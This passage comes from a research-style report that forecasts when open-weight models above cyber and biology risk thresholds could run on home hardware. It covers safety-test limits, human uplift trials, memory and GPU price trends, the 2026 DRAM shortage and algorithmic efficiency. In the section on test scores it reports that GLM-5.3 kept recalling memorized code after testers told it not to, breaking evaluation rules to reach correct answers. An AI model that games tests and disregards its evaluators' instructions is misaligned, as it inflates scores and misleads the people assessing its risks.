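Outside skeptics have focused on the consequences. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, noted on October 6 that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its weights were released. *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (Blanco, 2026) reports his view that this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used, especially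 if it ran on the attacker's own computer. A month is also a short time to plan, carry out and discover a serious attack.

### What a test score can miss

Some safety tests measure whether a model refuses a request, and others measure whether it could carry the request out. The BioTIER benchmark is a refusal test, and fifteen experts wrote its 542 prompts. A model should decline 398 of them when they come from ordinary users and answer the other 144. Such a test is useful for a hosted service but of little use for a downloaded model, whose owner can change how it responds. A forecast of local use has to rely on tests of ability, which can overstate or understate what a model can do.

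A model can score too high if its training data contains the test questions or their solutions, a problem called contamination. Irregular's testers told GLM-5.3 not to recall code it had memorized, but the model did so again and again. AsiaOne reports that the model could reach correct answers this way while breaking rules designed to test its abilities. Benchmarks of known vulnerabilities can have the same problem, because analyses of the bugs and their fixes may be public.

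Cheng and colleagues describe how Anthropic initially tested Mythos Preview by having it look for previously unknown flaws, which it could not have memorized. Such a test is hard to repeat on later models because unknown flaws differ in difficulty and stop being unknown once someone finds them. A fixed set of old bugs allows a fair comparison over time, but models are more likely to have seen those bugs in training.

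Written tests can also overstate practical skill. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of specialized questions about laboratory problems, the leading model, o3, scored 43.8%, while virologists who answered questions in their own areas scored 22.1%. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, caution that such a result doesn't show that a model can take an experiment from beginning to end. OpenAI placed o3 below High in biology, so a model can get about twice the specialists' score on such a test and still be judged to fall short of the hazard threshold.

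Newer tests are closer to practical work. On ABC-Bench, AI agents perform computer-based biology tasks, such as programming laboratory robots, and every agent tested outperformed the median expert. In three laboratory experiments, a robot running scripts written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high assembled DNA. A person without a robot would still need tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by doing laboratory work and find hard to put into words.

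Scores can be too low if testers put little effort into elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform at its best. The software around a model can raise scores a lot by letting the model plan, use tools and act on the results. Additional training can also raise them, so OpenAI trained gpt-oss further before testing it.

The number of attempts matters too. A model that succeeds in 12% of independent attempts has about a 72% chance of at least one success in ten. The chance is lower in practice, since a model may fail repeatedly at one task and succeed easily at another. Even so, a person with a model at home can keep trying for the price of electricity, if the device is fast enough.

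For this reason, a low score is weaker evidence than a high one. Unless contamination explains it, a high score means that the model has already crossed the threshold, while a low score might only mean that nobody has yet found the best way to use the model. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

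A model's uplift depends on both its ability and what people could do without it, so even an accurate measure of ability isn't enough to measure uplift. Companies often assess a model's marginal risk, or how much it adds to existing risk, and the result depends on the baseline. If each new open-weight model scores two points higher than the last, a developer who compares each release with its predecessor will never find a large increase, but the tenth release will be 20 points above the starting level. Stelling and colleagues see a similar danger in frameworks that measure risk relative to competitors. OpenAI's 2025 framework avoids the problem in its definition of High for biology by comparing a model with the tools available in 2021.

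Uplift also depends on the user. Zhang proposes that evaluators state six attributes of the assumed attacker: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organization, infrastructure, money and time. According to Chan and colleagues, people with some university training in biology may gain more from a model than complete beginners, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Specialists mainly gain speed and help with troubleshooting.

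### Trials with people

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give the same tasks to people with and without a model. Early trials found little effect. In an OpenAI study with 100 participants, adding GPT-4 to internet access improved accuracy on questions about creating biological threats only mildly at most, and the improvement was not statistically significant. The research organization RAND had teams write attack plans with and without a language model, and the plans did not differ significantly in viability.

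In a more recent randomized trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that modeled parts of a virology workflow. Chan and colleagues report that access to language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve the novices' ability to complete the tasks, although those with access made modest gains in intermediate progress. The researchers preregistered the design, and the investigators did not know which participants had access to a model.

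This trial is better evidence about physical work than any written test, but it doesn't rule out a substantial effect. Marshall and colleagues point out that many participants in both groups failed to complete the workflow, which reduced the trial's ability to detect a difference. For example, if 5% of people could complete a task without a model and 10% could with one, we would expect about four and eight successes from 153 people split into two equal groups. Chance alone often produces a gap that size, so a trial this small could easily miss a doubling of the success rate.

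On computer-based tasks, the effect was much larger than any found in the laboratory. In a 2026 study of eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. We can't tell from the ratio alone how capable they became, because it would be the same for an increase from 5% to about 21% as for one from 20% to about 83%.

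Some researchers think that the laboratory trials understate the risk. According to an analysis described by Chan and colleagues, others have exaggerated the barrier of tacit knowledge, and newer models can accurately guide a user through a demanding virology procedure. The age of the tested models is a serious limitation, since models have improved greatly since mid-2025. However, a novice may still fail to follow accurate guidance, and only a new laboratory trial could show how often novices succeed.

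Trials are too slow and expensive to repeat for every model, and the tested models may be a generation or more out of date by the time results arrive. Trials are most useful for checking whether a cheaper test predicts what people can do in practice. So far, the laboratory evidence gives little reason to assume that high scores in biology translate directly into practical success.

### Which crossings have dates

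A forecaster can date a crossing precisely if the threshold is a fixed score on a fixed test. The crossing date is the release date of the first model that reaches the score, though testing that model may take weeks or months.

| Level of ability | Closed models | Open-weight models | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds single exploits about as well as Mythos Preview | April 2026 | About the end of August 2026 | About three months |
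| Completes most multi-stage attacks in tests like Irregular's | By October 2026 | Not shown by October 2026 | Depends on the scenarios |
| Gives novices meaningful help with known biological threats | Mid-2025, if we accept two companies' precautionary judgments | No agreed date | A year or more |
| Helps experts develop new biological weapons | Below the threshold for Claude Opus 4.8, in Anthropic's judgment | No agreed date | Too large for a useful date |

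The crossing date for exploit building is the most certain. noze dates Z.ai's announcement of GLM-5.3 to August 14, and the weights followed after the two-week delay. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model for cybersecurity in June, had scored zero on the harder of Anthropic's two tests. If we require a model to come close to Mythos Preview on both tests, the crossing happened between the releases of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

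Using a different test could shift the estimated date of a crossing by months. AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on narrow cybersecurity tasks, but was closer to Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on longer simulated attacks. The estimated lag differs by three months between these tests, so a cybersecurity forecast should allow for at least that much uncertainty, even before accounting for smaller devices.

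In biology, the dates come from companies' judgments rather than a shared score. Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI first treated a system as High in biology with ChatGPT agent that July. Both companies described this as a precaution. Google still placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level in 2026. The laboratory trial tested models from about the time of the first two decisions and found no significant uplift, which adds to the doubt about the dates.

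The gpt-oss study suggests that open-weight models had not crossed the threshold by August 2025, at least by OpenAI's standard. If open models trail closed ones in biology by about a year or less, they may have reached the level that worried Anthropic and OpenAI by the summer of 2026. That estimate is inferred from a general lag, and it concerns only the level at which companies became cautious. A downloadable model that lets a novice succeed in a laboratory could arrive considerably later.

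## How fast phones, graphics cards and microcontrollers improve for their price

Once anyone can download a model above a capability threshold, better and cheaper devices can let more people run it, even if nobody makes the model smaller. A home device running a language model usually runs short of memory before it runs short of arithmetic capacity. Forecasters often summarize hardware progress as a roughly 1.3-fold yearly increase in computing per dollar, which measures arithmetic and not memory. Memory per dollar has grown far more slowly, and since 2025 it has fallen.

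### Operations, memory and bandwidth per dollar

The figure of 1.3 comes from *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) and covers leading data-center hardware. Epoch AI priced each chip at one-eighth of the inflation-adjusted price of a complete eight-chip Nvidia server. The sample has no gaming cards, phones or microcontrollers.

Epoch AI's newer estimate is higher. Across 24 data-center AI chips, the computing performance that buyers got per dollar grew 49% a year between 2023 and 2025, with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%. Performance per dollar barely rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so the average depends heavily on one change of product. Epoch multiplied each chip's operations by the number of bits in each operation, so using narrower numbers does not by itself raise measured performance. That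 is the right choice for this forecast, because the memory requirement S(t) already includes the savings from quantization.

In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) collected the specifications of 102 graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel, which Nvidia released for data centers between 2007 and 2025. They fitted separate exponential trends for arithmetic and memory. The growth rates below are theirs, and the other columns are calculated from those rates.

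| Quantity per dollar | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 40.8% | 2.0 years | 31-fold |
| Memory, all GPUs | 9.0% | 8.0 years | 2.4-fold |
| Memory, GPUs with GDDR | 11.4% | 6.4 years | 2.9-fold |
| Bandwidth, all GPUs | 7.8% | 9.2 years | 2.1-fold |
| Bandwidth, GPUs with GDDR | 4.6% | 15.4 years | 1.6-fold |

Gaming cards use GDDR memory, so those rows are the closest to what a home user can buy. Many data-center GPUs instead use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips and connects them to the processor through a very wide interface. HBM raised capacity and bandwidth quickly, but it also raised prices, which canceled most of the gain per dollar. Del Sozzo and colleagues did not adjust prices for inflation, so the real rates are a few percentage points higher.

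On measured trends, a dollar would buy two to three times as much memory after ten years, whereas applying the 1.3 figure to memory would give almost 14 times as much. Faster arithmetic mainly shortens the wait while a model processes a long prompt.

Even the faster arithmetic trend is modest compared with progress in software. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) used Rahman's figure to separate the causes of falling prices for AI models, and found that hardware contributed less than better algorithms did.

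### Gaming cards, phones and laptops

Nvidia's top mainstream gaming cards have gained a lot of memory since 2017, but almost none per dollar:

| Card | Launch | Launch price | Memory | Bandwidth | Memory per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 1080 Ti | 2017 | $699 | 11 GB | 484 GB/s | 15.7 GB |
| RTX 2080 Ti | 2018 | $999 | 11 GB | 616 GB/s | 11.0 GB |
| RTX 3090 | 2020 | $1,499 | 24 GB | 936 GB/s | 16.0 GB |
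| RTX 4090 | 2022 | $1,599 | 24 GB | 1,008 GB/s | 15.0 GB |
| RTX 5090 | 2025 | $1,999 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | 16.0 GB |

US consumer prices rose by about 30% between the first and last of these launches, so memory per dollar grew by less than 4% a year after inflation. Memory per card grew by about 15% a year, mainly because buyers paid more. A forecast based on the best gaming card can therefore show steady progress even when one based on a fixed $1,000 budget shows hardly any.

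Cheaper graphics cards offer more memory per dollar than high-end ones. The RTX 3060 had 12 GB for $329 in 2021, and one version of the RTX 5060 Ti had 16 GB for $429 in 2025, which is about 37 GB per $1,000 in both cases. Two of these 16 GB cards have as much memory as an RTX 5090 for less than half its launch price, and software can split a model between them. But each has only a quarter of the RTX 5090's bandwidth, so a dense model that fills both would run much more slowly than on an RTX 5090.

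Part of this stagnation is a commercial choice. Nvidia sells a professional card with the same type of chip as the RTX 5090 and 96 GB of memory at several times the price, and fewer customers would buy it if gaming cards had as much memory. Competition could quickly change Nvidia's choice, so the next generation of gaming cards could depart from the trend in either direction.

Memory per dollar grew faster in phones until recently. The iPhone X had 3 GB of memory in 2017, the iPhone 12 Pro 6 GB in 2020, the iPhone 15 Pro 8 GB in 2023 and the iPhone 17 Pro 12 GB in 2025. The starting price rose only from $999 to $1,099, so memory per dollar grew by about 17% a year. Expensive Android phones reached 12 GB much earlier and then stopped there, since few ordinary apps needed more. Samsung's Galaxy S20 Ultra had at least 12 GB in 2020, and the base S25 Ultra still had 12 GB five years later.

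In laptops with shared memory, the processor and graphics unit draw on the same pool, so a language model can use most of it. Apple's M1 Max laptop chip supported up to 64 GB in 2021, and the M3 Max supported up to 128 GB in 2023. The M4 Max kept that limit in 2024 but raised bandwidth from 400 to 546 GB per second. The minimum memory in Apple's basic laptop, the MacBook Air, had been 8 GB for years. Apple doubled it to 16 GB in 2024 and left the price at $999, a jump that a smooth trend would not have predicted.

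### Why memory became cheaper more slowly

The main memory in all these devices is dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), which stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny capacitor. According to AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte*, the price of DRAM fell about tenfold every five years between 1957 and 2020, so a dollar bought about 58% more memory each year. Since 2010 the price has fallen at a rate closer to tenfold in 14 years, which is only about 18% more memory per dollar each year. The iPhone series is close to the recent rate.

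Manufacturers used to make memory cheaper mainly by fitting more bits on each chip. *The Memory Wall* (Patel, Koch and Tanj, 2024) reports that density once doubled every 18 months, or about a hundredfold per decade, but only doubled over the last decade. Each cell's capacitor must hold enough charge to distinguish a one from a zero, so manufacturers have had to build capacitors taller to make up for the charge lost by making them narrower.

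Bandwidth has improved somewhat faster. Epoch AI found that memory bandwidth doubled about every four years across 47 machine-learning chips. An engineer at the chip company Rambus told Semiconductor Engineering that the speed of DRAM itself doubles every five to six years. Chip designers can increase bandwidth further by connecting more memory chips in parallel, but each connection takes up space, adds cost and uses power, which is a particular problem in a phone.

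### The 2026 memory shortage

DRAM prices began to rise in 2025 as AI data centers bought more memory than manufacturers could supply. The market research firm IDC explains in *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025) that the three largest manufacturers, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, moved production toward HBM and other data-center memory because it was more profitable. Their factory space is limited, so using wafers for HBM leaves fewer for phone memory.

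By August 2026, the cost of DRAM and NAND, the flash memory used for storage, had risen more than 300% in a year, according to *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026). Before most of this increase, IDC estimated that memory made up 15% to 20% of the component cost of a mid-range phone. If the price of that memory quadruples and nothing else changes, the phone's components cost 45% to 60% more in total. The manufacturer then has to charge more, fit less memory or stop making the phone.

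IDC's December forecast includes all three effects. Gangwar (2026) reports in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* that IDC expects phones to cost 28.7% more on average in 2026 than in 2025. A further increase of 16.5% the following year would bring the average to $682, about 50% above its 2025 level. IDC expects phone shipments to fall from 1.27 billion in 2025 to 953 million in 2027, and PC shipments to fall by more than a tenth in each of the two years. AI customers have already claimed about half of the available DRAM and NAND capacity.

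Shipments of cheap phones are falling fastest. IDC expects shipments of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027, according to TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026). Selling fewer cheap phones also raises the average price, even if no single phone becomes more expensive. If a company sells equal numbers of $150 and $750 phones, the average is $450. If it then sells half as many of the cheap ones, the average rises to $550. The 28.7% increase therefore overstates how much more a buyer pays for the same phone, but Gangwar reports that IDC also expects every major brand to raise its prices by 10% to 30%.

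For local AI, the effect on specifications matters as much as the price. IDC predicted in December 2025 that new flagship phones would stay at 12 GB of memory in 2026 rather than move to 16 GB. It also warned that PC makers might reduce memory just as more buyers wanted to run models on their own machines. Microsoft requires at least 16 GB for its Copilot+ AI PCs, and many expensive PCs were moving to 32 GB. Laptops with 16 GB were still on sale for under $500 in December 2026, but IDC said that year's holiday season might be the last chance to find a mainstream laptop at a budget price.

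### A delay or a break in the trend

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated the shortage. In December 2025, IDC's pessimistic scenario had average phone prices rising 6% to 8% in 2026. ICT Business' *Smartphone Market Forecast to Decline 13 Percent in 2026* reports that IDC's next forecast was a 14% rise, with memory prices stable by mid-2027. By August, IDC was forecasting a 27.6% rise, and Popal and colleagues expected memory prices to keep rising until at least 2028. The December forecast of some relief in the second half of 2028 may also be too optimistic. Gangwar mentions industry sources who expect the shortage to last until 2029 or 2030.

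IDC has described the shortage as a potentially permanent reallocation of the world's chip-making capacity. If data centers keep outbidding phone makers, new factories won't help home users much. TechSpot notes that manufacturers are likely to serve AI and server customers first when capacity grows in 2028. IDC (2026) did not expect prices to return to their 2025 level within its forecast period.

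However, high prices give manufacturers a strong reason to build factories, and memory shortages have often been followed by gluts. The three market leaders and the Chinese manufacturer CXMT plan to expand in 2028. Demand could also fall if AI companies cut their spending or learn to use less memory. Computer scientist Daniel Lemire, quoted by TechSpot, calls the price surge a "historical anomaly" and expects normal prices to return only if AI systems need less memory or manufacturers add capacity.

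How long the delay lasts depends on whether prices fall back to the old trend line or resume the old rate of decline from a higher level. TechSpot cites a J.P. Morgan estimate that memory prices have risen more than 400% since the start of 2024, to over five times their earlier level. If they started falling again at the rate AI Impacts measured after 2010, they would take almost ten years to return to that level. If a glut brought them back to the old trend line in 2029, the shortage would have no lasting effect on how much memory a dollar buys.

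The evidence so far fits a long delay in the improvement of memory per dollar better than a permanent end to it. Memory technology has not become worse, and the shortage depends on demand and factory space, which can both change. A reasonable assumption is that memory per dollar in home devices will not improve before late 2028 and will then recover over several years. The cheapest phones are an exception, because IDC considers models under $100 permanently uneconomical.

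Heavy spending on AI speeds up the development of capable models but, through the shortage, also raises the price of home devices that could run them. A collapse in AI spending would slow that development and lower those prices.

### Microcontrollers and on-chip memory

For working memory, most microcontrollers use static random-access memory (SRAM) on the same chip as the processor. SRAM is fast, but it usually takes six transistors to store one bit, while DRAM takes one transistor and a capacitor. The six transistors hold each other in a stable state, which works reliably only if they match closely. Random differences between transistors matter more as the transistors get smaller, so engineers can't shrink SRAM as easily as the logic circuits around it.

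Semiconductor Engineering's *Memory Wall Gets Higher* reports that SRAM's failure to shrink as fast as logic has become a much worse problem over the past five years. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fits about 1.6 times as much logic into the same area with its N3E process as with the older N5, but an SRAM cell takes up 0.021 square micrometers in both. At that size, the memory cells alone for the 3.9 GB one-bit Bonsai model would take up about 650 square millimeters. This is nearly the area of the largest data-center chips, and the process is far more expensive than those microcontroller makers normally use.

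Microcontrollers have nevertheless gained memory, partly because their makers are still moving from old manufacturing processes to newer ones. The Raspberry Pi Pico, a small board built around a microcontroller, cost $4 in 2021 and had 264 kilobytes of working memory. The Pico 2 cost $5 in 2024 and had 520 kilobytes, so memory per dollar grew by about 14% a year. Among more powerful chips, STMicroelectronics' STM32F4 had 192 kilobytes in 2011 and its STM32N6 had 4.2 megabytes in 2024, an increase of about 27% a year. Even at this faster rate, it would take almost 30 more years for such chips to hold the one-bit Bonsai in their own memory.

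The STM32N6 also has a built-in AI accelerator, a circuit designed for the multiplications in neural networks, which the company rates at 600 billion operations per second. This shifts the bottleneck from arithmetic to memory. At its rated speed, the accelerator would do the arithmetic for one token of the one-bit Bonsai in about a tenth of a second, compared with half an hour on Ngo's chip. But if external memory supplied 800 megabytes per second, reading the weights would still take almost five seconds per token.

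External memory is the practical way to give a microcontroller more room. Some versions of Espressif's ESP32-S3 have 512 kilobytes of memory on the chip and 8 megabytes of DRAM in the same package. The DRAM can hold about 16 million parameters at four bits each, twice as many as in Ngo's story model. Its connection to the chip carries at most about 160 megabytes per second, so a model that fills the DRAM can generate at most 20 tokens per second. Slow arithmetic would probably reduce that further. Manufacturers can also stack SRAM on top of the processor, but Semiconductor Engineering describes this as expensive.

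Several gigabytes of external DRAM would cost far more than the microcontroller itself. TechSpot reported in 2026 that the spot price of a common DDR4 memory chip had risen from $3.20 in early 2025 to $74.10. The article gives the chip's capacity as 16 gigabytes, but the earlier price fits a chip of 16 gigabits, or 2 gigabytes. On that reading, 4 gigabytes cost about $6 before the shortage and about $148 after it. A company that makes thermostats or toys would need a good reason to add even $6 of memory to a $5 microcontroller like the one that runs Oído's speech recognizer. Most microcontrollers also lack the circuits to control that much DRAM, so a device that had it would be closer to a single-board computer.

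A forecast for microcontrollers should therefore separate what an engineer could build from what ordinary appliances will contain. An engineer can already attach more memory to a suitable chip, but manufacturers will add it to ordinary appliances only if they find a use for local language models that customers will pay for.

### Physical limits

In 2023, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that conventional microprocessors could become at most about 200 times as energy-efficient as chips at the time. This was their central estimate, based on the energy needed to switch transistors, the energy lost in wiring and the current that leaks. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit operations per watt rose 55.4% a year in Nvidia's best data-center GPUs. At that pace, chips would reach the estimated limit in about 12 years, or by the mid-2030s. The estimate is uncertain, and users of *GATE* (2025),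 Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation, can set their own limit on hardware efficiency.

Engineers face other constraints before they reach that ceiling. The equipment that prints circuits onto silicon can expose only a limited area at once, and the largest GPUs nearly fill it. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that Nvidia responded by joining several pieces of silicon into one GPU. The power used by the best data-center GPU has also grown, from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts in 2025. Consumer devices can't follow that trend for long, because a desktop has to run from a household socket and a phone has to stay cool enough to hold.

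Memory is closer to its limits than arithmetic is, so the limits on memory matter more for a forecast of the next five to ten years. TechInsights' *DRAM Scaling Trend and Beyond* expects that the present DRAM cell design may reach its last generation at about 10 nanometers. Manufacturers would then need different designs, perhaps around 2028 or later. One candidate stores charge in a pair of transistors instead of a capacitor. A successful new design could bring back faster price declines, but factories would need years to produce it in volume.

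### New devices and the devices people own

A forecast date can refer to when a model will first run on any device on sale, on a typical new device, or on a typical device in use. These dates can be many years apart. The RTX 5090, the best gaming card today, has 32 GB of memory, but throughout 2025 the most common amount in Valve's monthly survey of computer gamers was 8 GB. A model that needs 20 GB would run on the RTX 5090 but not on most gamers' computers.

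The shortage widens this gap because people replace their devices less often. If 5 billion smartphones are in use, replacing them all would take about four years at the 2025 rate of shipments and more than five at the rate IDC expects for 2027. The average new phone may have more memory because the cheapest models are disappearing, but fewer people are getting new phones.

The relevant date depends on the user. Someone determined to run a particular model can do so once the first affordable computer capable of running it goes on sale. Someone who only tries what works on their current phone will have to wait until the devices already in use can run it.

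## How fast algorithms reduce the compute a capability needs

AI developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation by improving model design, training procedures and training data. Researchers call the combined effect algorithmic progress. Several estimates put it at a factor of two to three per year, much faster than memory per dollar grows. But these estimates measure the cost of training a model or using a hosted one, so a forecaster can't apply them directly to S(t), the memory that a model above a threshold needs.

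### Compute, price and size

*Training compute for a fixed performance* is the smallest number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model to a stated level of performance with the methods available on a given date. If that number falls from 10²² to 10²¹, algorithmic efficiency has risen tenfold. *Price at a fixed score* is the cost of running a whole test on a hosted model that reaches the stated score. It equals the number of tokens the model reads and writes, multiplied by the price per token.

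Training a language model takes roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A method that reaches the same performance with half the data halves C but leaves N unchanged, so the finished model needs as much memory as before.

Developers can even spend extra compute to make a model smaller. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token:

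L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

E is the loss that no model can avoid, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. With their constants, a model with 35 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion training tokens has the same expected loss as one with 17.5 billion parameters and 5.3 trillion tokens. The smaller model needs half the memory but takes 11% more compute to train.

Prices are also a poor guide to model size. They depend on how many parameters a model uses for each token, how many tokens it writes, and the provider's hardware and profit margin. A company can offer gpt-oss-120b cheaply because the model uses only about 5 billion of its 117 billion parameters for each token, but a device still has to store all 117 billion. Studies of capability density, which led to the so-called densing law, measure size directly.

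### Image classifiers, 2012 to 2019

The practice of fixing a level of performance and tracking the compute needed to reach it goes back to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). The paper's baseline was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier whose five best guesses include the right label for 79.1% of the test photographs in the ImageNet dataset. Hernandez and Brown trained later designs from scratch and counted the operations each one needed to match that accuracy.

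By 2019, the EfficientNet design took 44 times fewer operations to train than AlexNet. Training efficiency had doubled about every 16 months, or grown by a factor of 1.7 a year. EfficientNet needed 22 times fewer passes through the training photographs and half as many operations in each pass. GoogLeNet, an earlier design, needed 11 times fewer passes than AlexNet but more than twice as many operations in each. It took less compute to train but more to run, so its training efficiency would have been a misleading guide to what device it needed.

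The measured gain depends on small choices, such as how long AlexNet was trained. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. The method also doesn't count any progress made before a capability first appears, which Hernandez and Brown thought might be larger than the progress they measured.

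### Language models, 2012 to 2023

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated the trend for language models statistically instead of retraining them all. It used mostly published results, from the 231 models with enough information for the analysis, and measured performance by how well each model predicted text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, an older standard collection.

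They assumed that better methods act like extra parameters and extra data. In year Y, a model with N parameters and D training tokens performs as if it had

N × exp(a(Y − Y₀)) parameters and D × exp(b(Y − Y₀)) tokens

by the standards of a reference year Y₀. Ho and colleagues put these larger numbers into the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues and looked for the growth rates a and b that best fitted the 231 results. Compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at the combined rate a + b and doubles every ln 2 ÷ (a + b) years.

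In the preferred version of the statistical model, the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3). The compute needed therefore fell by a factor of 2^(12/8.4), or about 2.7, each year (1.8 to 6.3). Combining the ten versions that best predicted held-out results gave a halving time of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

For a home device, a matters more than b, because only a describes how fast the number of parameters needed for the same performance falls. When Ho and colleagues divided the progress between pairs of well-known models into its causes, more efficient use of data contributed about seven times as much as more efficient use of parameters. If that is right and the compute needed halves every 8.4 months, the number of parameters needed halves much more slowly. But the division is unreliable. Ho writes in Epoch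 AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed it. Ho and colleagues also warn that their original paper offers no compelling evidence that extremely small models can match much larger ones.

Ho also points out that the fit behind the total wrongly assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could lower the estimated growth rate by a factor of up to nine. With updated data, the interval for the yearly factor runs from 1.5 to 64.

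### Prices, 2024 to 2025

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues measured what it costs to use a model. They collected archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025, always from the cheapest provider, and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on a test. For GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, this gave 138 prices for 93 models. They then removed every model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, and fitted

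log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

to the rest. The logit function stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where an extra point is harder to gain. β₂ gives the rate at which the price changes when the score stays the same. The price fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on competition mathematics, which the paper summarizes as five to ten times a year.

Part of this fall in price could come from companies accepting lower profits. To reduce that effect, Gundlach and colleagues repeated the analysis with only open-weight models. Any provider can host these, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. Prices for these models fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold a year in mathematics. After dividing out hardware improvements, the yearly fall was about 3.2-fold on GPQA Diamond (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8) and 3.3-fold in mathematics.

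The paper makes a small error when it adjusts for hardware. Rahman found that performance per dollar improves by 30% a year, but the paper treats this as a 30% fall in cost and so divides by 1.43 instead of 1.3. Dividing by 1.3 would leave a factor of 3.5 on GPQA Diamond, well within the interval.

The choice of models matters far more. When all open-weight models were included, not just those that offered better value than their predecessors, the adjusted factor on GPQA Diamond was 0.85, which means no measurable progress. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers were pursuing other goals, such as speed. A forecast of when the first suitable model will appear should follow the best models rather than the average, so using only the better-value models is reasonable here, but it leaves just 35 prices for the estimate.

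The price of reaching a given score also fell at very different rates depending on the score. Among all models, it fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores on GPQA Diamond and 1.7-fold a year for the lowest. The price of a new capability may therefore fall quickly at first and more slowly later. If so, a single yearly factor would underestimate the decline just after a model first reaches the capability and overestimate it several years later.

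Byrnes (2026) argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the price estimate of about three and the training estimate of 2.7 don't confirm each other, because they describe different processes and agree by coincidence. In his view, prices fell mainly because developers distilled ever better large models into small ones. Distillation helps home users because the small models can run on their devices, but it would provide less improvement if developers stopped building better large models.

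### Gains that appear only at large scale

The trend Ho and colleagues found implies a total gain of about 22,000-fold over roughly a decade. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions produced it. They started with a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and replaced its newer components one at a time with older ones. Most of these changes altered the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the tested improvements, including the transformer itself, reduced the compute needed at small scale by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying their separate savings.

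They then trained transformers and LSTMs, the older type of network that transformers replaced, with different amounts of compute. The largest model had 29 million parameters. As compute C increased, the avoidable part of the loss fell in proportion to C^−0.093 for transformers and C^−0.067 for LSTMs. These exponents imply that each tenfold increase in a transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4, where the advantage is how many times more compute an LSTM needs to reach the same loss.

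Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues extended the two curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their reference budget for 2023. At that scale, they credit the switch from LSTMs to early transformers with a 352-fold efficiency gain. Training on more data relative to model size, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, contributed another factor of 3.7, and all other changes contributed a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. At 10¹⁶ operations, the total could be only about 20-fold, or 1.3-fold a year, which is less than the gain from hardware over the same period.

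There is fairly good evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. Within the experiments, it rose from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the required performance increased. The size of the advantage at 2023 budgets is much less certain because, as Epoch AI objects, the estimate extends the curves by about five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction and held the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

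In this result, "small" refers to training compute, not parameter count, so a model with few parameters can still benefit from the large-scale gains if it is trained with enough compute. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10²³ operations, more than 50 times the 2023 reference budget. The trained model still fits on an ordinary laptop at four bits per parameter.

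Models for microcontrollers are more likely to get little benefit from algorithmic progress. Training an 8.3-million-parameter model, the size of Ngo's, on half a billion tokens would take about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ operations, close to the scale at which the total gain was only 20-fold. A developer could use far more data, but beyond some point extra training can't compensate for having too few parameters, because the term A/Nᵅ in the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues depends on the number of parameters, N, and doesn't shrink as the amount of data, D, grows.

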